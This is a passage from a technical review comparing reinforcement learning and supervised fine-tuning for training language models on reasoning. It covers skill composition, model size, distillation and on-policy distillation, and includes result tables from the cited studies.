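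Full-solution support predicted the outcome much better than primitive coverage did. All nine starting points with a measured success improved, and eight of the nine without one stayed at zero. The models trained on F and 300 combinations improved even though they almost always failed at G alone. Qu accepts that the experiments do not show that primitive coverage adds any predictive power. Learning both operations may still help models benefit from training on combinations. In the table, a hundred combinations had no effect on models that had learned only F, but gave every model that had learned both operations enough successes for RL to build on.

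### Problems at the edge of ability

When a model cannot learn a whole task directly, a developer can train it on an easier combination of skills. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how much easier that combination should be. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on ten billion tokens of arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew all of the training data. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses did not raise pass@128.

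On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. The base model already solved nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had almost no room to improve. On problems with more than 10 operations, training with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42 percentage points. The base model could already solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, almost none of which it could solve. Training directly on the hardest problems did not bring the same gains.

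Zhang and colleagues use the term "edge of competence" for this middle range of problems, which the model usually fails on one attempt but sometimes solves when given many. They advise developers to select these problems for RL and to select again as the model improves, because problems that were too hard before will then fall in this range.

The difficulty of the training problems may also explain why Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a result that directly conflicts with Yuan and colleagues'. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve single problems in an unfamiliar arithmetic, then ran RL on chains of three to five problems. The model learned nothing from RL, even though it could solve the single problems. When the supervised data also included chains of two, RL extended the skill to the longer chains. Yuan and colleagues had started RL with pairs,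 which their model could already sometimes solve, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues included pairs only in the supervised data, and only in some runs. The models and tasks also differ, so this explanation needs a direct test.

In their other experiments, RL improved how models chose among methods they already knew but did not teach them a new one. Half the problems required finding the result of a calculation, which is easiest by working forwards, and half required finding an unknown input, which is easiest by working backwards. After RL, a model taught only to work forwards solved 99% of the first kind and 11% of the second. A model taught both methods picked between them at random at first, and RL raised its overall score from 47% to 96%.

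Before RL can combine skills, the model has to learn them. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems of all lengths in one setting, such as a zoo, plus a few two-operation problems in another. They then ran RL on both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the models failed to transfer long solutions to it after RL. At 1%, they succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The pretraining data totaled ten billion tokens, so even 1% gave the models substantial practice, about 100 million tokens.

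Mid-training can supply such practice later. With total compute held equal, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Zhang and colleagues got the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations when they used a fifth of the compute for RL, but using most of it for RL helped on the hardest problems. Adding a process reward raised pass@1 on the hardest problems by a further 4 to 5%.

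### How new procedures form during training

In a July 2026 study, Abdulsalam and colleagues tracked step by step how new procedures form. They pretrained a small model on replacement rules, such as ae → c and bc → a, applied one at a time in either direction. During RL, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time exceeded the limit, so the model needed shortcuts, such as replacing bae with a in one move.

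The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. At first, RL mainly made the single rules more reliable. Valid shortcuts became common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single rules by about iteration 12,500. By the end, most shortcuts the model used were ones it had used earlier in training.

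Rejection-sampling fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off. It also produced shortcuts, but many were invalid replacements that happened to occur in answers with the right final letter. GRPO compares the correct attempts in a group with the wrong ones, so it makes a step more likely only if the step is more common among the correct ones. If an invalid step appears in two of four successes and three of four failures, GRPO makes it less likely. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning doesn't make this comparison, so it reinforces the step in the two successes that contain it. This difference could also explain part of the gap that Yuan and colleagues found, although they did not test it.

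Pretraining again determined what RL could add. Shortcuts emerged when the pretraining data contained runs of consecutive reductions, but they hardly developed when it contained about as many reductions with fewer in a row. The model needed practice in doing reductions one after another, as well as in doing each one.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B and logic circuits. Supervised training taught the model to remove one gate per line, and RL used a limit of 128 tokens. Of 40 circuits that required compressing one line, the RL model solved 27 within 16 attempts. It solved 20 with two lines to compress, 6 with three and 4 with four. The starting model rarely solved any of these with 1,024 attempts. One of the new shortcuts had never been necessary during training, and the RL model applied it correctly on 7 of 9 circuits. It never used a structurally different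 simplification that would have helped on 11 circuits.

These problems are hard only because of the token limit. The starting model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solution fitted within the limit, so with more tokens it could probably have solved many of the others. RL gave it a shorter procedure, which is new behaviour but a more modest achievement than solving a problem that the starting model could not have solved with any number of tokens.

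### Reconciling the results with sharpening

Most of these results are compatible with RL sharpening single steps, because making a rare hand-over between skills reliable is enough to make long solutions common. Whether RL creates an ability then depends on whether we define the ability as performing the individual steps or as completing the whole solution.

The results of Zhang and colleagues offer a better explanation for why studies of released models missed such gains than the one Yuan and colleagues suggest. Pretraining on mathematics and code already covers much of what those studies' benchmarks test, which leaves RL little to add at large k. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks hid the gains by averaging over easy and hard problems, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern on individual problems.

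### From synthetic tasks to real ones

The prompt in the string task specifies which functions to combine and in what order, but real problems usually require the solver to find the combination. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, tested this by showing models pairs of input and output grids and asking for a program that converts one into the other. When the supervised training covered only one-step programs, GRPO produced no two-step solutions. With 250 suitable two-step examples in the supervised data, the models solved 33.6% of two-step tasks within 64 attempts. GRPO raised pass@64 by about two points, but it did not improve results at 256 or more attempts or enable the models to write deeper programs. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a similar limit for programs that simulate moving objects. RL helped models combine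 familiar kinds of motion, but success on qualitatively new kinds stayed near zero.

Correct parts also do not always add up to a correct whole. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, asked models for the length of the longest run of one symbol in a string. The longest runs in 01111 and 11200 are four and two symbols long, but joining the strings creates a run of six. Models trained on answers assembled from the two halves failed on nearly all strings where the run across the join was at least three symbols longer than any run in either half. The parts of a mathematical proof or a large program interact in many such ways, and there are usually several ways to divide it into parts, so it is difficult even to measure whether a model can do each part.

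The closest evidence from ordinary problems comes from *Composition-RL* (2026), which links existing problems so that the answer to one becomes an input to the next. After RL on linked pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of chains of three, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. Training on linked pairs also improved results on standard tests. However, these results are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the base model would have solved the same problems with many more attempts.

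## Model size and model ability

The case for giving small models SFT and large models RL has three premises:

1. Small models succeed less often than large ones at the same task.
2. RL learns little when successes are rare.
3. SFT can learn from a target answer even if the model would never have produced it.

The first premise holds only when the models being compared had similar pretraining. The second follows from the mathematics of the two updates. The third does not establish whether the target answers are worth learning. Even if all three are true, they support only half of the rule, because they imply that a large model can learn by RL but not that it learns more by RL than it would from good target answers.

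### Experiments that fit the rule

*Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT with reinforcement learning on four vision-language models, which read images as well as text. Both methods used problems from the same collection. For SFT, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B generated the target answers, and the researchers filtered them by rejection sampling. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks of mathematics problems with images, and the change in percentage points after each kind of training. DAPO is the variant of GRPO that skips uninformative groups.

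| Model | Before training | SFT | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | +2.7 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | +8.6 | +6.6 | +7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | +8.1 | +6.3 | +8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | +4.7 | +5.3 | +7.1 |

SFT beat GRPO by about two points on the three weaker models and lost to it on the strongest. Size alone can't explain the switch, because SFT won on one of the two 7-billion-parameter models and lost on the other. Starting accuracy explains it better. As starting accuracy rises down the table, SFT's lead over DAPO falls from 2.0 points to 0.7, then −0.1, then −2.4.

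Yu and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of correct attempts from weaker models, but their numbers only partly fit that explanation. Between the older and the newer 7-billion-parameter model, the gain from RL fell slightly instead of growing, while the gain from SFT fell by almost half. A likelier reason for the switch in the strongest model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is that it had less to learn from the target answers, some of which it had generated itself.

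The smallest model, by contrast, gained little from either method. If a shortage of mixed groups had been its only problem, DAPO should have helped, since it keeps sampling until it has a batch of them. But DAPO did slightly worse than GRPO on this model, although the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

Which method worked better also depended on the amount of data. With 1,000 to 5,000 problems, SFT beat GRPO on every model Yu and colleagues tested, and SFT on 2,000 examples roughly matched GRPO on 20,000. From 10,000 problems upwards, GRPO kept improving, while SFT levelled off or got slightly worse. A developer with 2,000 good worked solutions might therefore choose SFT even for the strongest of these models.

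RL failed more plainly in *Lightweight Yet Secure* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to find and repair security problems in scripts for PowerShell, Microsoft's language for administering Windows. Each answer had to list the problems in a fixed machine-readable format and then give the repaired script. A good list earned up to 20 points and a good repair up to 10, but a badly formatted answer lost about 20.

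When the researchers applied RL directly to the base model, its average reward fell to the formatting penalty and stayed there. Group-relative RL learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts, so it has no learning signal when every attempt gets the same penalty. Showing the model an example of the format did not help. The model sometimes copied the template word for word or left the fields empty. The researchers stopped the run early.

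SFT on about 40,000 examples solved the formatting problem completely, and the model then produced scripts that passed the security checks 77.6% of the time. RL after SFT raised this to 88.0%. The experiment supports the second and third premises, but it doesn't show whether size matters, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues did not try direct RL on a larger model. The base model lacked the ability to produce an unusual output format. After SFT and RL, it scored about the same as an 8-billion-parameter model with SFT alone (87.8%), though the larger model had made only three passes over the data instead of ten.

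### Models of the same size

Model size alone does not determine how much a model gains from RL. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compares Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, both trained on the number puzzle Countdown with 250 steps of PPO and four attempts per prompt. The two models started at a similarly low accuracy. Qwen began writing much longer answers around step 30 and ended at about 60% accuracy, while Llama ended at 30%.

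Starting accuracy does not explain this result either. The study's explanation is that Qwen already had useful habits, such as checking its results and backing out of a failed approach, and Llama mostly lacked them. Suppose one model solves 2% of puzzles by a lucky first guess, and another solves 2% by trying combinations and checking each one. Their accuracy is the same, but only the second uses a method that RL can reinforce and that will work on other puzzles. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* reports that priming a model with examples of these habits before RL improved its results, which suggests that the habits themselves made a difference.

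A small model can also learn from RL when its initial success rate is very low. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025), Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 0.4% of Countdown puzzles, while a Qwen2.5-3B model trained on the game with RL alone solved 47.9%. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about ten times the size, solved only slightly more, at 51.5%. At a success rate of 0.4%, only about 3% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. Learning is therefore slow at first, but a batch of several hundred prompts would still include a few informative groups.

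RL can even be the better method at half a billion parameters. In *A Technical Study into 0.5B Reasoning Language Models*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on about 7,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They compared RL to SFT on the dataset's solutions and to distillation from a larger model's worked solutions.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 31.4% |
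| SFT | 30.9% | 12.2% |
| Distillation | 42.3% | 15.2% |
| RL | 54.0% | 32.4% |

This model's success rate makes it an excellent candidate for RL, even though it is far too small by the usual rule. It solves 45% of its training problems, so it should produce many mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers. The benefit was narrow, though, with a gain of five problems out of 500 on MATH500, a harder test.

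These results also weaken the third premise. SFT did give this model a training signal on every example, but the model got worse. The instruct version had already learned a way of solving problems from far more data, and four passes over the new solutions may have replaced it with a less effective one. The base version also did better with RL, scoring 34.2% on GSM8K compared with 21.6% with SFT. SFT helped all four models in Yu and colleagues' study, where the target answers came from the same model family. Whether a small model benefits from SFT therefore depends a good deal on the source of the answers.

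Size is a poor guide to starting accuracy across generations of models. Zhuang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-0.6B, a later model only slightly larger than Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Before any extra training, it solved 73.7% of GSM8K, compared with 45.5% for the older model. That difference is more than three times the gain from RL. ICLR Blogposts' *JustRL*, which describes a simple RL recipe for two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models, notes that researchers increasingly use RL on models of 1 to 10 billion parameters to go beyond what distillation achieves.

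### How much of a model RL has to change

Another possible argument for the rule is that small models lack the capacity to learn by RL. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested a related question, which is how many adjustable numbers each method needs. They froze the whole model and added a small correction to each weight matrix $W$:

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\right)V^{\top}$$

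The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the few directions in which $W$ acts most strongly, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$. Since many weight matrices can share the same $v_i$, the entire update can consist of 13 numbers, or even one.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76% on the GSM8K math benchmark before further training. Training 13 parameters raised its score to 91% with reinforcement learning (RL) and 83% with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). With 120 parameters, RL reached 95% and SFT only 84%. SFT worked best with at least a million trained parameters.

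Morris and colleagues suggest that the reason is the amount of information the model must absorb under each method. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit. Their GSM8K runs made three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, so the rewards contained at most 90,000 bits. SFT trains the model to reproduce whole texts. If an average target answer contains 100 bits that the model could not have predicted, 7,500 answers contain 750,000 bits, and much of that is wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. SFT does not mark which parts matter, so the model is trained to reproduce all of them.

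The same reasoning shows why rare successes are a problem for RL. An attempt with a 50% chance of success yields one bit of information on average, but one with a 0.1% chance yields only about 0.011 bits. A small update is enough for RL when the reward is informative, but the reward is rarely informative for a very weak model.

The experiments varied the size of the update more than the size of the model, so they only weakly test whether RL suits small models better than SFT does, as it should if limited room for change is the main obstacle. When they did compare models, the larger ones got more of the full improvement from a small update. On six mathematics benchmarks, an update with 13 trained parameters gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about 66% of the improvement from training all its parameters. For the 3-billion-parameter version, 16 trained parameters gave about 29%. This is plausibly because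 the larger model already has more of the necessary knowledge, so RL only has to change how it answers, for example by making it write longer solutions.

Pretraining also mattered. Qwen models needed roughly a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining and caution that their results cover only mathematics.

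### Pretraining and the returns to reinforcement learning

Separating the effect of model size from that of pretraining requires varying both and running the same RL on every model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, because small models can learn to play it and every move is easy to check. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used SFT to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used GRPO to train models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, on chess puzzles, with a reward only if every move was correct.

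Their results fit a simple formula for accuracy after RL:

$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\left(\log_{10}C-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

$C$ is the amount of computation used for RL, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount, here $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. $L$ is the model's pretraining loss on games it has not seen, $N$ is its number of parameters, and $T$ is the number of tokens it was pretrained on. The first term, $f(L)$, is the accuracy at the reference amount, and $g$ is the number of percentage points gained for each tenfold increase in $C$. If $f(L)$ is 50% and $g$ is 8 points, the formula predicts 42% accuracy with a tenth of the reference computation and 34% with a hundredth.

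Model size affects the first term only through pretraining loss. A small model pretrained for longer can reach the same loss as a larger one, and the formula then gives both the same accuracy at $C_{\text{ref}}$. The fit is close, with an absolute rank correlation between pretraining loss and accuracy after RL of 0.93 at the lowest amount of RL and 0.99 at the highest. Pretraining loss predicted accuracy better after a lot of RL than before any.

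In the second term, the number of pretraining tokens mattered more than the number of parameters. Models pretrained on more games improved faster during RL. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, larger ones improved slightly faster.

The chess models all learned from the same kind of data in the same way, so a model with a lower loss was probably better on both easy and hard positions. That would explain why loss predicts so much here. But in general, two models with the same loss can have very different coverage, so there is no reason to expect the formula to rank a Qwen model against a Llama model by their losses.

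Shen and colleagues repeated the test on mathematics with model size held constant. They took 14 checkpoints from the pretraining of one 1-billion-parameter language model, after between 10 and 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same SFT and RL. The later checkpoints reached higher accuracy and improved faster during RL, which size cannot explain. Because the checkpoints come from a single pretraining run, they are weaker evidence than 14 separate models would be.

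In the chess experiments, the best share of computation for RL depended on the total compute budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. With a small budget, additional pretraining helped more than additional RL. Using the formula to compare model sizes, Shen and colleagues estimate that the best share for RL rises from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million. The larger models in this comparison also have larger budgets, and the rise within the 20-million-parameter model suggests that budget explains much of the difference between sizes. The estimates therefore give less support for using RL on larger models than they appear to.

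These figures are for pass@1. RL raised the smallest model's pass@16 at first, but the larger models' pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Additional pretraining often raised pass@16 more than RL with the same amount of computation.

Task difficulty can hide or reverse these patterns. On easy puzzles, the strongest models were already close to the maximum score, so they gained little from RL and appeared to learn slowly. Shen and colleagues therefore fitted the formula only to puzzles of intermediate difficulty. RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred when puzzles were easy. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred.

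### Reinforcement learning on a trillion parameters

*Ring-Zero* (July 2026) tests the rule on large models. It describes RL without prior SFT on two pretrained models from the same family, one with a trillion parameters and one with 104 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger model uses 63 billion and the smaller uses 7.4 billion.

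Even the trillion-parameter model rarely produced long, step-by-step solutions, so the researchers chose an RL algorithm that gives more weight to unlikely tokens. On the smaller model, algorithms of this kind reduced the share of groups with no successful attempt faster than GRPO did, but were less stable. The choice of algorithm therefore partly determines how much a shortage of successful attempts limits a run.

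With the same training set-up, the larger model learned much more than the smaller one. It solved 89.1% of AIME 2024 and 83.3% of AIME 2025 after 3,600 steps, while the smaller model solved 71.7% and 63.5% after 5,200 steps. The larger model also began to structure its solutions and check its own work without a reward for this, whereas the smaller model needed a reward designed for that purpose.

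*Ring-Zero* presents this as greater sample efficiency, which is accurate per attempt, but the larger model compares less favourably per unit of computation. It uses about 8.5 times as many parameters for each token, so if answers were equally long, its 3,600 steps used roughly six times as much computation as the smaller model's 5,200. The paper also states that the gap between the models widens on harder benchmarks, but its figures show no clear trend. Across six competition sets, the gap ranges from 16 to 22 points and is smallest on the set where both models scored lowest.

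More parameters did not remove the limit on coverage either. The larger model's pass@1024 rose early and later levelled off, which the researchers interpret as a period of discovery followed by a longer period of sharpening. They also expect that RL cannot supply mathematical concepts or proof techniques missing from the pretraining data, whatever the size of the model.

The result that least fits the rule comes from the 104-billion-parameter model. As an alternative to RL, the researchers also fine-tuned its base version on answers from the expert, apparently the trillion-parameter model, that the first stage of RL had produced.

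| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 billion, its own RL | 71.2% | 63.5% | 65.3% |
| 104 billion, SFT on the expert's answers | 86.2% | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| 1 trillion, first stage of RL | 89.1% | 83.3% | 84.2% |

The 104-billion-parameter model is large by usual standards and was able to learn by RL, but it still did 13 to 15 points better with SFT. DeepSeek had also found SFT better when it compared the two methods on a smaller model. SFT had the advantage because there was a stronger model to learn from. The trillion-parameter model had no such teacher in this project, so it had to improve mainly through RL.

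Limits on answer length can affect scores as much as a large difference in model size. A later stage of training gave the trillion-parameter model three modes. On AIME 2026, it scored 68.8% in the mode trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, only slightly better than the 104-billion-parameter model after RL. It scored 90.8% in the mode trained with a 16,000-token limit and 91.4% in the longest mode. But doubling the smaller model's limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens during training made its answers nearly twice as long and barely raised its reward. An experiment that gives a small and a large model the same tight limit may partly measure which of them writes more concisely.

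### What size still predicts

Within one generation of a model family, larger models usually succeed more often before RL begins. The 7-billion-parameter models of Yu and colleagues started about 7 to 9 points ahead of their smaller counterparts. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 1.9% of the time and the 3-billion-parameter version 0.4%. A developer choosing between two sizes can reasonably expect the larger one to produce more successes for RL to reinforce.

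The larger model's attempts take more computation, however, because the computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use. A model with a tenth of the parameters can make about ten times as many attempts with the same computation, so if its success rate is also a tenth as high, it will produce the same number of successes. On Countdown, the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded almost five times as often but used about two and a half times as much computation per token. For answers of equal length, it would produce about twice as many successes with the same computation. A newer small model or a better prompt could easily cancel this modest advantage.

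## Learning from a stronger model's answers

Most strong small reasoning models get their ability from distillation. A company that has trained a large reasoning model can use it to write hundreds of thousands of worked solutions, then train a smaller model on them with SFT. The small model learns from every token, even on problems it almost never solves on its own. The 104-billion-parameter model in *Ring-Zero* also gained more from a larger model's answers than from its own RL, so the advantage is not limited to small models.

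### DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion parameters

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made this approach popular. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 800,000 samples generated with R1, and used no RL on these models. The smallest scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, where OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 9.3%. GPT-4o stayed well ahead on graduate-level science (49.9% to 33.8%) and programming (32.9% to 16.9%), so the transfer was narrower than the AIME scores suggest.

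DeepSeek tested whether RL alone could do as well as SFT on R1's answers by running RL on Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps and comparing the result with the same base model after SFT.

| Benchmark | RL | SFT on R1's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 25.6 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 60.0% | 83.3% | 23.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 7.1 |
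| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% | 17.0 |

The distilled model did better with one attempt at AIME than the RL model did with a majority vote over 64 attempts. RL did worse even though it generated over five million answers, at 512 per step, while SFT made two or three passes over 800,000. The usual rule of thumb is that a 32-billion-parameter model is large enough for RL to be the right choice, but SFT clearly worked better here.

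DeepSeek's earlier RL runs on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, and the answers grew longer and became repetitive. The company therefore recommends large models for RL without prior SFT. But in another of its experiments, RL worked on a 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining suited the task. Qwen2-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 through RL, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version.

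The gap between SFT and RL also varies, and DeepSeek's 25-point gap on AIME comes from one teacher, one base model and one RL recipe. Mistral found a much narrower gap with Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model on which RL alone came close to SFT on a larger Magistral model's answers.

### What 920 examples can teach

In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used far less data. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the answers for five passes. They compared the resulting model with three published RL models built on the same base.

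| | Distilled | DAPO | Open-Reasoner-Zero | SimpleRL-Zoo | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 920 | 17,000 | 57,000 | 8,000 | – |
| AIME 2024 | 61.2% | 50.6% | 41.9% | 27.3% | 16.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 32.9% | 33.3% | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 34.6% | 13.8% | 20.9% | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.0% | 48.7% | 57.7% | 48.4% | 34.9% |

HMMT is a hard high-school mathematics tournament. On AIME 2024, training on 920 examples produced about four-fifths of the improvement that DeepSeek got from 800,000, although the two teams' test settings differ. The three RL models' scores span 23 points, so any comparison with "RL" depends heavily on which RL model is used.

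Such a small dataset can't teach much mathematics, and Hu and colleagues think it mainly taught the model a way of working through problems. R1 and the distilled model often write words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", which tend to mark a doubt or a change of approach. The base model rarely writes them, and RL did not make them much more common. When the researchers blocked these words, the distilled model's scores dropped but stayed comparable, so it had learned more than just to use these words.

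We would expect this from the difference in weighting between SFT and RL, since the base model almost never shows the habit. Answer length probably matters too. On AIME 2024, the distilled model wrote about 14,000 tokens per answer and the DAPO model about 7,900.

Distillation also raises coverage. In Yue and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every k. Hu and colleagues found similar results over a smaller range of k. On HMMT, pass@8 was 10.0% for the base model, 38.3% for the best RL model and 65.0% for the distilled one. The extra coverage comes from R1's answers, which contain lines of reasoning that the student would hardly ever have sampled on its own.

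### A good teacher, good answers and a student that can follow

A larger teacher helps only if it is better at the task. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics. The model scored 75.9% on MATH-500 after its own GRPO training, but only 71.5% after distillation from an ordinary Qwen3-8B. When the researchers first trained that teacher with GRPO on the same problems, the student reached 79.3%. A 14-billion-parameter teacher was no better (78.6%). The order was the same with Llama models, where an ordinary 70-billion-parameter teacher left an 8-billion-parameter student at 55.4%, below the 59.8% it reached with its own GRPO.

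Wrong answers from the teacher may do less damage than expected. Hu and colleagues did not filter R1's solutions, of which 85.4% were correct, so about 134 of their 920 examples ended in a wrong answer. But when Lin and Ie made 20% of the training answers wrong, they lost six points on FinQA. The difference may be that a long solution with a wrong ending still contains many sound steps, while a short wrong answer contains nothing else to learn from. Checking answers still takes little effort where a verifier exists, and it would be more necessary with a teacher that is right only half the time.

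The last condition is the student's size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises 2025 work by Li and colleagues on what they call the small model learnability gap. They found that small students did not consistently benefit from long reasoning by strong teachers, and did better with shorter reasoning from smaller teachers. For example, distillation halved the MATH500 score of Zhuang and colleagues' half-billion-parameter model.

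Better solutions can produce a worse student because SFT puts the most weight on the tokens to which the student assigns the lowest probability, and an unfamiliar style of reasoning contains many of them. A small model may learn to produce the hesitations and changes of direction without being able to use them. But the gap doesn't imply a fixed minimum size, since DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student learned from R1's long solutions and scored 83.9% on MATH-500. That student had a base model specialised in mathematics and 800,000 training examples, and either could explain why it did better than other small models.

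### When checking is worth more than copying

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a student model learned more from a weaker model's grading than from a stronger model's answers. The task was to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". A language model turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A verifier with 20 billion parameters answered these questions about the student's response, and the reward was the share of requirements the response met. The alternative was SFT on answers from GPT-OSS-120B, which is six times the size of the verifier.

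| | IFEval (instructions) | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B before training | 73.9% | 87.6% | 35.7% |
| SFT on the 120B model's answers | 81.9% | 83.6% | 31.8% |
| RL with the 20B verifier | 84.2% | 89.6% | 39.3% |

The drop in mathematics performance after SFT is an example of forgetting, which a later section covers. The result on the task itself makes sense because the student already met all the requirements on most prompts, so it had plenty of successes to reinforce. Checking whether a response has three bullet points is also much easier than writing a good response.

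However, RL also relied on a strong model, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists. In shorter runs with the same 20-billion-parameter verifier, the student reached 82.4% with R1's checklists but 75.1% with checklists it wrote itself before training. Most of the gain depended on a larger model's knowledge, which the student received through the reward.

### On-policy distillation, step by step

Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, written at the company Thinking Machines, compares SFT on a teacher's answers to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose positions a novice will rarely reach. RL is like playing alone and hearing only who won. On-policy distillation is like playing one's own games while a coach grades every move. It works as follows:

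1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token at that point. It writes nothing itself.
3. Each token gets an advantage, the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. An ordinary policy-gradient update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

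Averaged over the student's answers, this procedure minimises the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher, which *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) writes as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. Suppose the problem is 2 + 3 × 4, and the student writes "First add 2 and 3 to get 5", which is the wrong order of operations. Three of its tokens might score like this:

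| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| add | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 |

The penalty falls almost entirely on "add", where the mistake happened. The sum that follows is correct, so it receives little or no penalty from the teacher. An outcome reward would have penalised all three tokens equally. On-policy distillation also doesn't require a verifier or a successful attempt.

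This method needs the teacher's token probabilities, and the teacher and student must usually divide text into the same tokens. A developer who can see only a commercial model's answers can still use SFT.

The direction of the KL divergence matters as well. SFT on samples from the teacher minimises forward KL, which takes its average over the teacher's answers. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that forward KL pushes a student to cover everything the teacher might do, while reverse KL lets it settle on one thing the teacher does often. Imagine a teacher that uses two good methods equally, and two students that are each too limited to copy it exactly:

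| | Teacher | Broad student | Narrow student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good method 1 | 49.5% | 35% | 98% |
| Good method 2 | 49.5% | 35% | 1% |
| Bad method | 1% | 30% | 1% |
| Forward KL | | 0.31 | 1.59 |
| Reverse KL | | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours the broad student, although it uses the bad method 30% of the time, while reverse KL favours the narrow student, which is nearly always right but almost never uses the second method. The narrow student is usually the better choice for a small model that will get one attempt per question.

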